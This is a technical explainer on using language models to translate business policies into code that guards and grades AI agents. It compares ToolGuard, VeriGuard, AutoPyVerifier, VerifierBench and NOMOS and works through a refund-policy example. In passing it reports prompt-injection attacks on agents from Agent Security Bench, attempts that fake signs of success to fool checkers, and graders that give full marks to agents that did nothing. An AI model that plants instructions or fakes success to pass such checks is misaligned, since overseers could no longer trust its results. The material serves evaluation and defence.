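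Zwerdling and colleagues tested each stage on the airline from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They first listed by hand the policy passages that apply to each of the airline's 14 tools. GPT-4o found 77% of these passages, and 88% of the passages it listed were right. The missed passages matter more than the wrong ones, because an expert can easily delete a wrong entry but has to reread the policy document to notice a missing one. Padding the document with irrelevant policies made the results worse, though less so when the relevant part came last.

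The researchers scored the code with 61 tests that were separate from the generated ones. One researcher wrote these tests and another reviewed them. The tests covered the six tools that change data, with 25 compliant cases and 36 violations.

| Model that wrote the guards | Source of the rules | Tests passed (average over tools) | Lowest and highest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Handmade list | 82% | 54%, 100% |
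| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Handmade list | 80% | 50%, 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Handmade list | 72% | 0%, 100% |
| GPT-4o | Handmade list | 31% | 0%, 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o's list | 75% | 54%, 100% |

These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the relative size of the losses is still informative. Even with a perfect list of rules, the best guards failed about one test in five, and replacing the handmade list with a generated one lost only another seven points. The generation loop is meant to produce guards that pass every generated test, so much of the shortfall probably lies in situations those tests never covered. Yu and colleagues say that ToolGuard's certificate covers only what its generated tests cover.

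The guards were wrong more often on compliant cases than on violations. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to invented code that stopped guards from running to the end, whether or not the case was compliant. Such a guard can't approve a legitimate request, but it will appear to catch every violation if the test counts any error as a refusal.

The researchers then ran an agent on 22 airline tasks, ten times each. With guards, its success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks it completed on all ten attempts rose from five to eleven. The automatically generated guards raised 217 objections across 100 of the 220 runs. Completion rates don't show how many of those objections were justified, and the paper notes that a needless alert can do as much damage as a missed one.

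Like other gates, ToolGuard can't check the shop's email clause. The test also used only one benchmark, with a short policy. Langflow, a tool for building agents, already uses ToolGuard in a beta component. According to the component's documentation, *Policies (Beta)*, developers type in their rules, have ToolGuard generate the code, and reuse the saved code in later runs.

### VeriGuard: code with a proof

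Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, adds a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. A language model writes a policy function and, separately, a list of logical statements that the function must satisfy. Another step looks for ambiguities in the request and prompts the user to clarify them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading and records it as an assumption. The system then generates tests and repairs the function until it passes them, much as ToolGuard does.

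For the last step, a model rewrites the logical statements as a contract. Nagini, a program that analyses Python code without running it, tries to prove that the function keeps to the contract. For the approval clause, read as a limit on each refund, the result might look like this:

```python
def allow_refund(amount: int, approved: bool) -> bool:
    Requires(amount > 0)
    Ensures(Implies(amount > 200 and not approved, not Result()))
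    Ensures(Implies(amount <= 200 or approved, Result()))
    return amount <= 200 or approved
```

The "Requires" line is a precondition, which must be true before the function runs. The "Ensures" lines are postconditions, which must be true of its return value, written "Result()". The first postcondition requires the function to refuse any refund over $200 that lacks approval. The second requires it to allow all other refunds. Without the second, a function that refused every refund would satisfy the contract, and Nagini would prove it correct.

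If the model had written "amount < 200" in the last line, the function would refuse an unapproved refund of exactly $200. Tests with refunds of $150 and $260 would not reveal this. Nagini would fail to prove the second postcondition, and VeriGuard would send the error back to the model for another attempt.

The proof shows that the code matches the contract for every positive amount, with or without approval. Like the Cedar proofs, it doesn't show that the contract matches the policy. This contract includes only one amount and a yes-or-no approval, so it can't add up two refunds on an order or check that an approval is for the right order. If the shop's policy requires either, the function is wrong even though the proof succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the language model writing the constraints can get them wrong, so the guarantee depends on a user checking that they match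 the intended policy.

The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs. When the agent proposes an action, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. The model can take these from different places. In the example from the paper's prompt, it finds one email address in the request and takes a second from the result of a lookup. But on the violating run, a model asked whether the refund has approval could read "approved by supervisor" and answer True, although that approval was for a different order. The function would then behave as proved and allow the refund.

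The shop could reduce this risk by passing in the order number and the set of approved orders, so that code compares them and the model only copies numbers. If the grader has the run as structured data, ordinary code can also read the values, without a model.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard mainly on security. On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against planted instructions, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and none succeeded against one with VeriGuard. A model judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. The response to a violation made a large difference. Task completion under VeriGuard was 38.1% when it only blocked each offending action, and 63.3% when it withheld the suspicious tool call but told the agent which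 policy it had broken and let it make a new plan. The comparison therefore doesn't necessarily show that checking actions with code works better than using a model judge.

The researchers added the components one at a time and saw successful attacks fall to zero before they added the proof, so the benchmark can't measure how much safety the proof contributes.

Two smaller tests are closer to grading, because the system only has to allow or deny. On access rules for hospital databases, VeriGuard was right every time. On rules about what particular users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of violations, but about 9% of its refusals were mistaken. Neither test required the system to match one event with an earlier one.

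### AutoPyVerifier: code that fits the labels

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) takes a task description and a collection of model outputs, each labelled right or wrong, and searches for a few short Python functions that together reproduce the labels. Unlike ToolGuard and VeriGuard, which translate text, it learns from the labels, although its prompts also include the task description.

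The search starts with up to three sets of functions written by a language model. Normally an output passes if every function in the set returns true, though the model can write a different rule for combining them. The system gives each set a score:

- score = F1 + α √(log(1 + *T*) ÷ (1 + *t*)) − β *m* + γ *f*

F1 measures agreement with the labels as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the second term, *T* is the number of selections so far and *t* is how often the system has selected this particular set, so the term favours sets selected less often. With natural logarithms, after 20 selections the term is 1.74 for a set never selected and 0.78 for one selected four times, before multiplying by α. A set scores lower the more functions, *m*, it has. The last term rewards a set that correctly classifies more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones.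 For such a set *f* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The researchers tune the weights α, β and γ for each task.

The system shows a "critic" model the code of the highest-scoring set of functions, along with some of the set's false positives and false negatives. The critic identifies loopholes, excessive restrictions and redundant checks. A "modifier" model then writes up to three revised sets, which the system scores and adds to the pool. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the highest F1, preferring the smaller one in a tie. The final sets had between one and six functions.

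The code may import only a few standard libraries and may not use files, the network or commands that execute other code. The instructions also forbid copying labels into it. As in VeriGuard, however, the functions can rely on values that a language model extracts from the output, so a fixed function may still receive unreliable inputs.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used outputs from GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics (AIME), programming, multi-step function calls and instruction following. They ran the search with each of five models in turn. The largest gain was on function calls, where F1 rose 55.0 points, from 30.1 to 85.1, with GPT-5.4 running the search. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the highest final F1 on that task, 96.4.

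Some of the gains start from checkers that may have given every answer the same verdict. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, so a program that rejected every answer would have an F1 of 0 for right answers and 77.6 for wrong ones, which averages 38.8. Three of the five models started at exactly 38.8. If the researchers averaged F1 over both classes in this way, those models' first checkers were probably rejecting everything. By the same arithmetic, a checker on the instruction-following benchmark would score 25.7 for accepting everything and 39.5 for rejecting everything. GPT-5.4 mini went from 25.7 to 39.5 there, so its checker may only have switched from accepting everything to rejecting everything.

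The scores also come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search. As a harder test, the researchers applied the finished functions to another model's answers to the same benchmarks. Many still scored well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions for instruction following, for example, scored 79.5, compared with 81.5 before. But GPT-5.4's functions for function calls fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than GPT-5.4's first attempt. The equivalent for a shop would be tuning a checker on one agent's conversations and then using it to grade a different agent.

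Letting GPT-4.1 run the learned functions on a draft before answering also raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 17.0 points, depending on the benchmark.

None of the four benchmarks involves a company policy, and a function fitted to labels may not check what a policy says. If every violating run in the shop's collection happened to be long, a function that failed any run with more than ten calls would score well, though no clause limits the number of calls. In the experiments, the search shifted from checking that certain items were present to checking internal consistency, but checks of format and structure were still the most common. Such checks may predict whether an answer is right without testing what makes it right.

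### Tests, contracts and labels as the authority

ToolGuard accepts a checker if it agrees with generated tests, VeriGuard if it agrees with a contract, and AutoPyVerifier if it agrees with labels. The choice of standard matters a lot for the open question about split refunds. For example, the shop might want the $200 limit to apply to an order's total, while the policy still only requires approval for "refunds over $200".

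ToolGuard would get this right only if one of the generated examples happened to contain two refunds on the same order. Examples with single refunds of $150 and $260 fit both readings, and code that compares each refund with $200 would pass every test. The tests and the code also come from the same list of rules, so the same misreading can appear in both.

VeriGuard is the only one of the three with a step for asking the user about such ambiguities. The user's answer goes into the contract, and the proof shows that the code satisfies it. If VeriGuard runs unattended, a model chooses a reading instead, and the proof can succeed even if that reading is wrong.

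AutoPyVerifier depends on the judgment of whoever graded the runs. If the grader failed runs with split refunds, the search may favour a checker that adds up the amounts, even though the policy never mentions a total. This could help a company whose experienced staff apply unwritten rules. But if graders usually overlooked missing emails, the search would favour a checker that misses them too. The search also has no violations to learn from for a clause that no run in the collection breaks, and someone has to grade all the runs before it can start.

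The examples, the contract and the labels also differ in who can correct them. The shop's policy owner can read ToolGuard's examples without knowing how to program, and can add missing ones, such as two $150 refunds on one order or an approval for the wrong order. Reviewing a contract takes some familiarity with logic, though this one is only three lines long. A reviewer can easily question the label on a single run, but would find it much harder to notice what kinds of runs are missing from the collection. A shop could have its policy owner complete the examples, then score the finished code on hand-graded runs that weren't used to write it.

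## How accurate model-written checkers are

A shop can learn how far to trust its own finished checker by scoring it on hand-graded runs. Yin and colleagues scored almost 8,000 model-written checkers this way. Their benchmark, VerifierBench, contains 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95, an agent succeeds by making the right tool calls. In 80, it has to leave a simulated environment in the right state, for example with the right order exchanged. The other 47 are software repairs. The state-based tasks are most like the shop's refunds, and 32 of them are customer-service tasks from τ²-bench.

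For each task, a model gets the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task, plus a description of the checker's inputs and outputs. It has 90 minutes to write one program that returns pass or fail for any attempt at the task. It can test its draft on attempts it makes up, but it never sees the benchmark's own checker or the hidden attempts used to score the program. There are 4,993 hidden attempts, about 22 per task.

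| Kind of attempt | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | 222 | pass |
| The same solution with irrelevant details changed | 840 | pass |
| A different permitted method | 504 | pass |
| An ordinary error, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value | 2,629 | fail |
| An attack, such as a faked sign of success | 798 | fail |

The 504 attempts that use a different method are especially relevant to policies, which usually permit several sequences of steps.

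### Screening the labels

A benchmark like this is only as good as its labels. Yin and colleagues labelled each attempt from the task's requirements and then put the attempts and the source benchmark's own checker through six checks:

1. Run the benchmark's checker on every attempt and compare its verdict with the label.
2. Run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict stays the same.
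3. Link each verdict to the exact attempt and checker version that produced it.
4. Confirm that no two attempts in a task give the checker identical information but carry opposite labels.
5. Confirm that the attempts would expose a checker that passes everything, one that fails everything, and one that passes only the reference solution.
6. Alter one check in the benchmark's checker and confirm that at least one attempt now gets a different verdict.

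The attempts exposed all 1,410 alterations of this kind that the researchers made. The screening removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of those 37, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

Published graders for customer service have similar faults. Zhang and colleagues took the reference solutions of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, removed single steps or slightly changed single values, and graded the results with the official grader. It accepted at least one of these wrong attempts on 33 tasks. On another 23, an agent that did nothing received full marks.

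### Acceptance and rejection

VerifierBench's main score combines the two rates from the first section, in percentage points:

- score = acceptance rate + rejection rate − 100

The researchers calculate both rates for each task and average each across tasks, so every task counts equally. A crash or a missing program earns no credit. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that passes everything, fails everything or guesses at random scores 0.

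Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same open-source harness, Pi. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working until it finishes. The table shows the top five models and the bottom two.

| Model | Acceptance rate (%) | Rejection rate (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 |
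| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5 | 96.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 14.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 |

All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid attempts and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Crashes explain only part of the low acceptance, since the checkers explicitly returned "fail" for 57% to 100% of the valid attempts that did not pass.

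The averages over all 19 models differ greatly between types of task:

| Type of task | Acceptance rate (%) | Rejection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2 | 85.8 |
| State of the environment | 27.7 | 85.2 |
| Software repair | 40.2 | 90.6 |

On the state-based tasks, Qwen3.7 Plus had the highest acceptance rate, at 49.0%, while GPT-6-astra, the overall leader, had 31.0%. GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted no attacks on these tasks, but accepted only 23.0% of the valid attempts.

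Checkers also accepted invalid attempts, usually because the model left out a requirement. One task asked the agent to change the location in a user's profile. The checker written by Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the new location but did not adequately check that the name and email address were unchanged. It accepted all six valid attempts and 12 of the 18 invalid ones.

The choice of harness had a large effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the best result of all 36 combinations of model and harness, when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. No alternative harness improved every model tested in it, and reasoning effort settings also differed, so these results can't show which part of a harness matters.

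One retail task, exchanging a pair of earbuds, illustrates how such differences can arise. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange in the simulated shop, saved the resulting state and wrote a checker that compared attempts with that state. The checker accepted all nine valid attempts. In Pi, the same model wrote down an exchange it expected to work but never managed to run, and its checker accepted none of the valid attempts. Both checkers rejected all eight invalid attempts.

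More reasoning effort did not help overall. In a separate experiment with GPT-6-astra, going from low to high effort raised the score by 0.5 points in Pi and lowered it by 1.3 in Claude Code. On state-based tasks, the score fell by 5.4 points in Pi and 3.6 in Claude Code. The model could run actions in the environment only 20 times per task, for exploring and testing combined, and at high effort it may have used these up too early. In Pi, it exceeded the limit before writing any version of the checker on 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks at high effort, and on none at low effort.

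### Checkers that fail every run

Most false rejections come from checkers that fail every attempt at their task, valid or not. In stored results for nine of the models, such checkers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. An average acceptance rate of 67% therefore does not mean that each checker wrongly fails a third of the valid attempts.

In the experiment on reasoning effort, the checkers varied widely in how many valid attempts they accepted. Of the 222 checkers GPT-6-astra wrote in Pi at low effort, 123 accepted every valid attempt, 76 accepted none, and only 23 accepted some but not all.

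In the same experiment, 75 of the 222 checkers rejected every attempt, which lowered the average acceptance rate and raised the average rejection rate. On average, the 222 checkers accepted 64.0% of valid attempts and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. These figures imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of valid attempts and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, so model-written checkers that don't reject everything are fairly accurate on these tasks.

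Testing checkers on a single attempt known to be valid would expose any that fail every attempt. But the model writing the checker has no such attempt. It has to produce a valid attempt itself, using the same reading of the task that it used to write the checker.

### The forbidden look-up

Yin and colleagues read the code and working records of 16 faulty checkers from 12 tasks to find out why the models had not noticed their mistakes. They picked these checkers to explain failures, so the counts don't show how common each cause is.

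In one banking task from τ²-bench, the agent has to submit a customer's card application and record a reason for closure. It may also look up the customer's dispute history with get_user_dispute_history_7291, a tool that only reads data. GPT-6-astra wrote a checker meant to fail any agent that made unrelated changes. The checker rejected calls to any tool outside a list of permitted tools, but GPT-6-astra had left the dispute look-up off that list, although it appeared in the public list of tools. All nine valid attempts used the look-up, so the checker failed them all for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation".

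The model tested the checker on an attempt that was supposed to pass. That attempt also left out the look-up, so it could not have revealed the gap in the list. The test failed, but only because the model had used up its 20 runs of the environment and the checker could not replay the attempt. The model submitted the checker anyway and wrote in its final message that it had not finished testing it on a valid attempt.

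Eight of the 16 faulty checkers were like this one, in that no valid attempt ever passed during testing. The other eight gave the intended results in their self-tests, but those tests used only attempts that the faulty condition happened to allow. One of these checkers judged repairs to Django, a web framework, and rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task didn't forbid such changes. The model's own test repair edited a different file and passed, while all four hidden valid repairs edited an `__init__.py` file and failed.

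Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. Another example, from outside the 16, involves a DNA-analysis tool with an optional argument that defaults to "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus's checker treated a missing argument as empty text, so it failed four of the nine valid attempts. Every self-test that was meant to pass had included the argument explicitly.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped. More invalid attempts would not have helped either, because a checker can reject an invalid attempt for the wrong reason and still pass the test. In the shop example, the same problem would arise if the translator assumed that agents always verify the customer before requesting approval. It would write a checker that requires this order and test it on runs that follow this order, so every test would pass.

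### τ²-bench on its own

Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the 32 τ²-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on VerifierBench, measured it on 58 of the benchmark's airline and banking tasks. They ran GLM-5.2 in several harnesses and compared the resulting checkers' verdicts with the official ones. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement, and counted missing verdicts as wrong.

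Among the seven ordinary harnesses, kappa ranged from 0.16 for Gemini CLI to 0.73 for Claude Code. Pi, the harness behind VerifierBench's main ranking, reached 0.24. Veritas, the researchers' own system, reached 0.79. Its lead over Claude Code is smaller than the 0.08 difference between two Claude Code runs with the same setup, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. The wide spread across systems is harder to attribute to variation between runs. Even the four systems that delivered a checker for every task ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

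The test that produced the kappa of 0.79 was easier than VerifierBench's state-based tasks, where results look much worse. Each task had at most three attempts to check: an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. None was designed to reach the goal by another permitted route. The checkers also received the database from before and after each attempt, while VerifierBench's state checkers get a record of the agent's actions and may have to replay it.

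Veritas gives the model a library of rules from the domain, such as airline operations, and nine principles for writing checkers. One principle is to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. Removing the principles lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same harness reached with no additions. The model wrote more checks, and these rejected more correct attempts. A model that translates a long policy without advice on restraint could easily do the same.

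Two of the paper's cases resemble the shop's identity clause and its unanswered questions. In a banking task, the researchers removed the call that logs the identity check from an otherwise correct run. A checker written in one of the ordinary harnesses still passed the run. It counted a conversation in which the agent asked for personal details and the customer gave a date of birth as verification, even though the database contained no record of one.

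In an airline task, a customer with silver status books a basic-economy ticket and wants to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag under the policy. The model writing the checker had not been given the policy, so in Claude Code it searched the stored bookings, saw that no basic-economy booking included a bag and concluded that the allowance was zero. As a result, its checker marked a correct booking as wrong. Some of the errors in this study are therefore wrong guesses about rules that a model translating a policy would be given.

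### From single tasks to a standing policy

The checkers in both studies decide whether an agent completed one particular task. Whoever writes such a checker knows what the customer wants and can often work out what the database should contain afterwards. A policy checker has to handle any request, including ones that no clause covers. But a single clause is usually simpler than a whole task, and the translator has the clause's text to work from. The figures are therefore only indirect evidence of how accurate checkers for standing policies are, and could understate or overstate their accuracy.

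The τ²-bench labels also grade the result of a task rather than compliance with the whole policy. For example, the policy allows only one tool call at a time, but the benchmark does not grade this. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline runs without a gate, 34.5% of the agents' turns with tool calls contained several calls. A checker could omit this rule and still agree with every official verdict.

A direct test would translate a whole policy once, run the program on a set of agent runs, and compare its verdicts with people's labels. Several studies have done part of this. The VIGIL study included labelled runs, but its model wrote new rules for each one. Palumbo and colleagues translated the whole airline policy ten times, but they measured how many tasks an agent completed under each version. *AgentPolicyForge* uses 114 runs from VIOLA, a collection of multi-agent runs labelled for violations,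 but it scores a guard in which a language model judges each call. A team could score a translated policy on such runs too.

Language models have made the rules inexpensive to write. *ActPlane* reports that translating one policy costs $0.028 with a model, compared with roughly $11 for an engineer. The $0.028 does not cover checking whether the rule is correct.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) comes closer to a company's situation because it uses standing rules, taken from the contribution policies of software projects. Claude Opus 5 wrote a checker for each of 823 mandatory rules. Each checker has a precondition, which finds the work the rule applies to, and a postcondition, which tests that work. If the precondition finds nothing, the verdict is "inapplicable", so agents get no credit for rules that never came up. The paper warns that a precondition that is too broad exaggerates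 how often a rule applies, and that one that is too narrow hides violations.

Suppose that 20 of 100 runs contain a refund and that the agent breaks the shop's identity clause in five of them. The clause applies only to runs with a refund, so the agent's compliance rate is 75%. A checker that counts the other 80 runs as passes reports 95%. Suppose instead that the precondition finds only refunds over $200, which occur in eight runs, one of them a violation. The checker then reports 88% and misses the other four violations.

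### What the errors do to a grade

Someone who knows a checker's acceptance and rejection rates can work out what score it will give an agent. Let *c* be the share of runs in which the agent really complies, *a* the acceptance rate and *r* the rejection rate, all written as fractions. The share of runs that pass is:

- reported score = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)

At GPT-6-astra's overall rates from VerifierBench, a checker accepts 67.4% of compliant runs and misses 5.4% of violating runs. An agent that complies in 80% of its runs would then have a pass rate of 0.8 × 0.674 + 0.2 × 0.054 = 0.550, or 55.0%. An agent that always complied would have a pass rate of 67.4%, and one that never did would have 5.4%. On state-based tasks, where the same model's rates are 31.0% of compliant runs accepted and 98.1% of violating runs caught, the agent that complies in 80% of its runs would have a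 pass rate of only 25%.

Solving the equation for *c* gives a correction:

- *c* = (reported score − (1 − *r*)) ÷ (*a* + *r* − 1)

For the first example, this gives (0.550 − 0.054) ÷ 0.620 = 0.80, the true value. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The divisor is VerifierBench's score divided by 100, so the correction becomes less reliable as the checker gets worse. An error of one percentage point in the reported score becomes 1.6 points after correction with a checker that scores 62, and more than nine points with one that scores 10.6.

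The correction assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for every agent. This is often false for a fixed program, because it makes the same mistake on every run of a certain kind, and agents differ in what kinds of runs they produce. Suppose a second agent also complies in 80% of its runs but often looks up the customer's history before paying a refund. The policy permits this, but the checker usually rejects runs that include it, so it accepts only 40% of this agent's compliant runs.

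| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| True compliance | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate for this agent's runs | 67.4% | 40% |
| Reported score | 55.0% | 33.1% |
| Score after correction with the first agent's rates | 80% | 45% |

The two agents are equally compliant, but their reported scores differ by 22 points. The correction widens the gap to 35 points.

Errors like these can also reverse a ranking. A third agent might comply in only 60% of its runs but follow the expected sequence so closely that the checker accepts 90% of those compliant runs. It would score 56%, just ahead of the first agent, which complies far more often.

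Measuring the acceptance rate separately for each agent would address this, but it requires many runs labelled by people. With 50 compliant runs, an acceptance rate of 67% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. If the true rate is at the upper end of that range, the corrected score for the first agent is 66%. If it is at the lower end, the formula gives an impossible score of slightly more than 100%. To find 50 compliant runs, people would have to label about 62 of the agent's runs. If they chose those runs at random, they could estimate the agent's compliance to within about ten points from the labels alone. When a checker is this inaccurate, it is better to put the effort into repairing it.

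The 67.4% acceptance rate is an average over 222 checkers, but the calculation above treats it as the rate of a single checker. A team that commissions one checker is more likely to get one that accepts nearly all compliant runs or none. With the 97% and 92% rates calculated above for working checkers, the first agent would score 79%, very close to the truth. With a checker that fails everything, every agent would score 0%, and the scores couldn't be corrected because *a* + *r* − 1 would be zero.

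The more clauses a policy has, the more likely it is that at least one clause's checker fails everything. If the shop fails a run whenever any of its three clause checkers does, one such checker is enough to fail every run. If each checker has a one-in-three chance of failing everything, as in VerifierBench, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the three does is about 70%. Single clauses may well be easier to check than VerifierBench's tasks, which would lower that figure. If the shop reports each clause separately, a clause on which every agent scores 0% is easy to spot.

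## Typical translation errors and the tests that expose them

Most translation errors fall into a few kinds, and most kinds leave a recognisable sign in the grades. The table shows eight kinds in the refund policy. The row on the self-blocking rule uses a stricter identity clause, because the shop's own clause covers only refunds.

| Error | Policy text | Faulty check | Sign in the grades | Cheapest test |
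|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost order | Verify identity before any refund | A run with a refund must contain an identity check somewhere | Agents that verify after paying pass | Swap the two calls in a compliant run |
| Reversed polarity | Refunds over $200 need approval | A refund over $200 fails if a supervisor approved it | Careful agents score below careless ones | One compliant and one violating run |
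| Dropped qualifier | Refunds over $200 need approval | Every refund needs approval | Failures cluster on small refunds | A $50 refund without approval |
| Scope too wide | Verify identity before any refund | Approval requests also need an earlier identity check | Agents that request approval first fail | A compliant run in that order |
| Wrong argument | The approval must be for that order | Any earlier approval counts | Agents pass with approval for a different order | A run with such an approval |
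| Self-blocking rule | Verify identity before any other action | Every call, including verify_identity, needs an earlier identity check | Every run with a tool call fails | See whether the rule covers verify_identity itself |
| Vacuous check | After a refund, send an email | The check looks for a tool called "refund" | Every agent scores 100% | Count how often the trigger occurs |
| Omitted clause | No refunds to listed customers | None | None | Look for the clause in the coverage table |

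An overall score can hide a reversed check. Suppose eight of 100 runs contain a refund over $200, and the agent obtains approval in seven of them. Its true compliance rate for the approval clause is 99%. The reversed check fails the seven approved refunds and passes the unapproved one, which produces a plausible but wrong rate of 93%.

A checker that drops a qualifier can fail compliant runs or pass violating ones. If a clause requires a supervisor's approval for amounts over $200, a checker that omits "over $200" fails compliant runs involving smaller amounts. VIGIL's rule made this kind of error when it lost the word "bulk". A checker that omits "a supervisor's" passes runs in which only someone else gave approval.

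The qualifier may also be pages away from the rule. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an airline's refund policy that begins by denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later section lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned the two passages into separate rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both eligible and ineligible for a refund. A grader with only the first rule would fail an agent that correctly refunded such a passenger. Testing the grader on one compliant run for each exception in the document would expose the fault.

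Using strong until instead of weak until also makes the scope too wide, because the formula then requires a verification even in conversations without a refund. A wrong argument can also cause false rejections. If the checker compares the order number in a refund with the customer number in an identity check, the two never match and the checker rejects every refund.

The errors in the last two rows are the hardest to notice from scores alone. A vacuous check gives every agent 100%, as does a sound check when every agent complies. An omitted clause doesn't appear in the report.

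### Checking rules without any runs

Software can find several of these errors before anyone collects a run. Yu and colleagues measured how often they occur in NOMOS, which compiles the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into gates. Each rule links a policy sentence to a condition and a list of tools, which it forbids either while the condition is true or until it becomes true. The condition must come from a fixed list, prepared by people, of 34 conditions such as "the reservation is in basic economy". One accompanying table records which arguments each condition reads, and another records which tools can satisfy it.

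NOMOS works in four passes:

1. PARSE cuts the document into clauses and notes the section each came from.
2. EXTRACT has a language model turn each clause into candidate rules, five times over. No other pass uses a model.
3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the tool descriptions and the two tables, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It then keeps what a majority of the five attempts produced.
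4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

With gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, the second pass produced 79 candidates for the airline and 53 for the retailer. The third pass found these structural faults, meaning that the rule named real tools but could not work properly:

| Fault | Airline (of 79) | Retail (of 53) |
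|---|---|---|
| The rule covers all tools, and the software can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

No candidate was rejected for naming a nonexistent tool. The vote and the merging of duplicates left ten airline rules and five retail rules. The percentages therefore describe raw candidates, many of which repeat the same rule, so they do not give the chance that a particular clause is mistranslated.

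The login rule from the first section is an example of the last fault in the table, because it blocked the two lookup tools that perform the login. RESOLVE removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest.

In an earlier version of NOMOS, the model wrote rules freely, and some had reversed polarity, meaning they blocked exactly the case that the policy permitted. In the later version, the model may only complete the phrase "block when…" with a condition from a list, and software works out whether the rule is a prohibition or a requirement. The researchers saw no more reversals of this kind.

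To measure the checks' effect, Yu and colleagues froze a separate set of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and ran the third pass with different checks switched off. All the resulting rules could function when every check was on, but eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not when every check was off. The perfect result with every check on was to be expected, because the test for whether a rule can function uses much the same definitions as the checks, so the failures without checks are more informative.

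A stronger model did not remove the need for checks. A frontier model produced 91 candidate rules for the airline, and six of them read an argument that the tool did not have. Another rule required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools, although none of those tools performs authentication. NOMOS discarded that rule when it loaded the file; otherwise, the gate would have refused every call.

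### Faults that pass every static check

A rule can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. In a trial compilation for a telecom company, the policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiled rule reversed this by forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. It passed every static check because the tool and the condition both existed and were compatible.

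Yu and colleagues exposed this error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations of an agent without a gate, using only runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. They therefore count refusals separately for each pairing of a rule with a tool, since removing the whole rule would have discarded a useful restriction.

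NOMOS flags a pairing for repair if it refuses at least 90% of such calls. The researchers chose 90% rather than 100% because the faulty rule had let two calls through, so the threshold was fitted to the one error it is known to catch. It misses milder faults. The airline policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it lets those passengers change cabin. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, and the compiled rule blocked it for every basic economy reservation. Replay did not flag this rule, although all 15 calls it refused in the successful airline runs were requests to change only the cabin, and at least four of those changes were permitted. For the other 11, a model judge objected on grounds that the rule doesn't cover, such as how the agent had presented the price.

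Comparing the compiled rules with 16 airline rules that the researchers had written by hand did not expose the mistake either. The handwritten rule for basic economy contained the same mistake, and the handwritten rules also refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused in the recorded runs.

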